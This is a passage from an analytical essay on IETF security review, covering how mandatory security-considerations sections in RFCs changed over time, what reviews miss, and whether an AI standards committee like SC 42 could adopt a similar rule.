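An average can also hide a few cases that need far more work. In October 2019 the IESG warned working group chairs about "late surprises", problems that require substantial changes to a protocol, and listed difficult subjects so that chairs could consult experts earlier (IETF's *Tricky cross-area topics* (2019)). Farrell and Tschofenig likewise warn that changing basic design decisions late is "very costly". Whitaker and colleagues found that about half of RFCs gained security text gradually as the draft neared completion. The drafts' authors had not necessarily neglected security, because nobody can analyse a feature before it is designed.

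With about 20 documents a month and 50 reviewers, each reviewer gets a new document every two and a half months. That seems manageable, but it excludes documents that return for a second or third check, and the directorate includes the chairs of the security area's own working groups, who have other work.

Reviewing everything also wastes some effort. Weiler (2012) reviewed a list of frequently asked questions about travel and reported that nothing in it affected security. The directors' time is probably the tighter limit, because they both run working groups and judge drafts. Klensin (2005) complained that this combination had overloaded the IESG and confused its two roles.

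### What the reviews catch and miss

Nobody is known to have counted the defects that security reviews catch. The best available evidence concerns the text of the documents. Whitaker and colleagues analysed 8,437 RFCs and compared three periods:

| | Before the 1993 rule | Between the rule and the 2003 guidance | After the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
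| Average length of the section | 39 words | 170 words | 324 words |
| Topics covered, out of ten | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The rule does not fully explain the first row, because most authors had started to include the section shortly before it became compulsory. They may have known that the rule was coming. The sections became longer and broader only afterwards, which is better evidence that the rule mattered. But the internet was also becoming commercial and attacks were increasing, so authors might have written more about security without the rule. Longer sections do not necessarily make a protocol safer, and Whitaker and colleagues did not measure the security of the resulting products.

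One example is RFC 8342, a 2018 standard for managing network settings. Its security section had 115 words, close to the typical length, and wrongly stated that the design had no security impact. Researchers later found that the standard did not specify who should delete expired traffic rules, so an attacker could disable a network. A reviewer who checked only that the section existed and looked normal would have missed the problem.

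Unclear wording elsewhere in a document can also cause harm. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) links vague and inconsistent RFCs to security flaws in software for RPKI, which helps networks check who may announce a block of internet addresses. The paper's reviewers cautioned that some differences between programs may reflect developers' choices rather than faults in the standards.

The guidance is also dated. Whitaker and colleagues list several subjects missing from RFC 3552, including multi-factor authentication and attacks that exploit processor design. Nir and Westerlund (2016), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, proposed a revision, but their draft expired. McFadden and Mills (2020), in *RFC3552 Research Methodology*, set out to study whether security sections had kept up with new threats. The results, which the IETF (2020) published as slides, showed no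 major change in the language of these sections since 2003.

### Universal review or a separate group

A separate security group can write a good standard that few people use. By 1997, two IETF standards for secure email, PEM and MOSS, had failed to win acceptance, while PGP, which was developed outside the IETF, was in use around the world. Security extensions for internet addresses and routing had existed for years by 2019 but were rarely used. Compulsory review avoids part of this problem, because anyone writing a new protocol has to deal with security before publishing it.

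But reviewers need existing standards to recommend. They can tell the designers of a messaging protocol to encrypt its traffic, but they cannot write a new encryption standard during a last call. Reviewers also see most designs after the main decisions have been made, and a working group that has spent almost three years on a draft will resist starting again. Similarly, JTC 21, the European AI committee, rewrote its cybersecurity draft because of the Commission's comments.

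The IETF does both, since its security area writes protocols such as TLS and its directorate checks how other groups use them.

In 2019, Whitaker and colleagues knew of no other standards body that required a security section, and they recommended that IEEE, ITU and others adopt the requirement. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, could adopt a similar rule for AI safety. A standard on data quality would then have to explain, for example, how poor data might lead a medical system to miss an illness. The rule could be as short as Postel's, so it would take much less time to write than a safety standard.

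Useful guidance would take longer. The IETF took ten years to get from its rule to RFC 3552, even though engineers broadly agreed on what an attacker could do to a message. AI experts have no comparable agreement on how a general-purpose model might cause harm. SC 42 also has no equivalent of an area director who can hold a draft over one unanswered safety question. Unless its chair or enough national bodies were willing to reject weak sections, authors could satisfy the rule with an empty sentence like the one from 1990.
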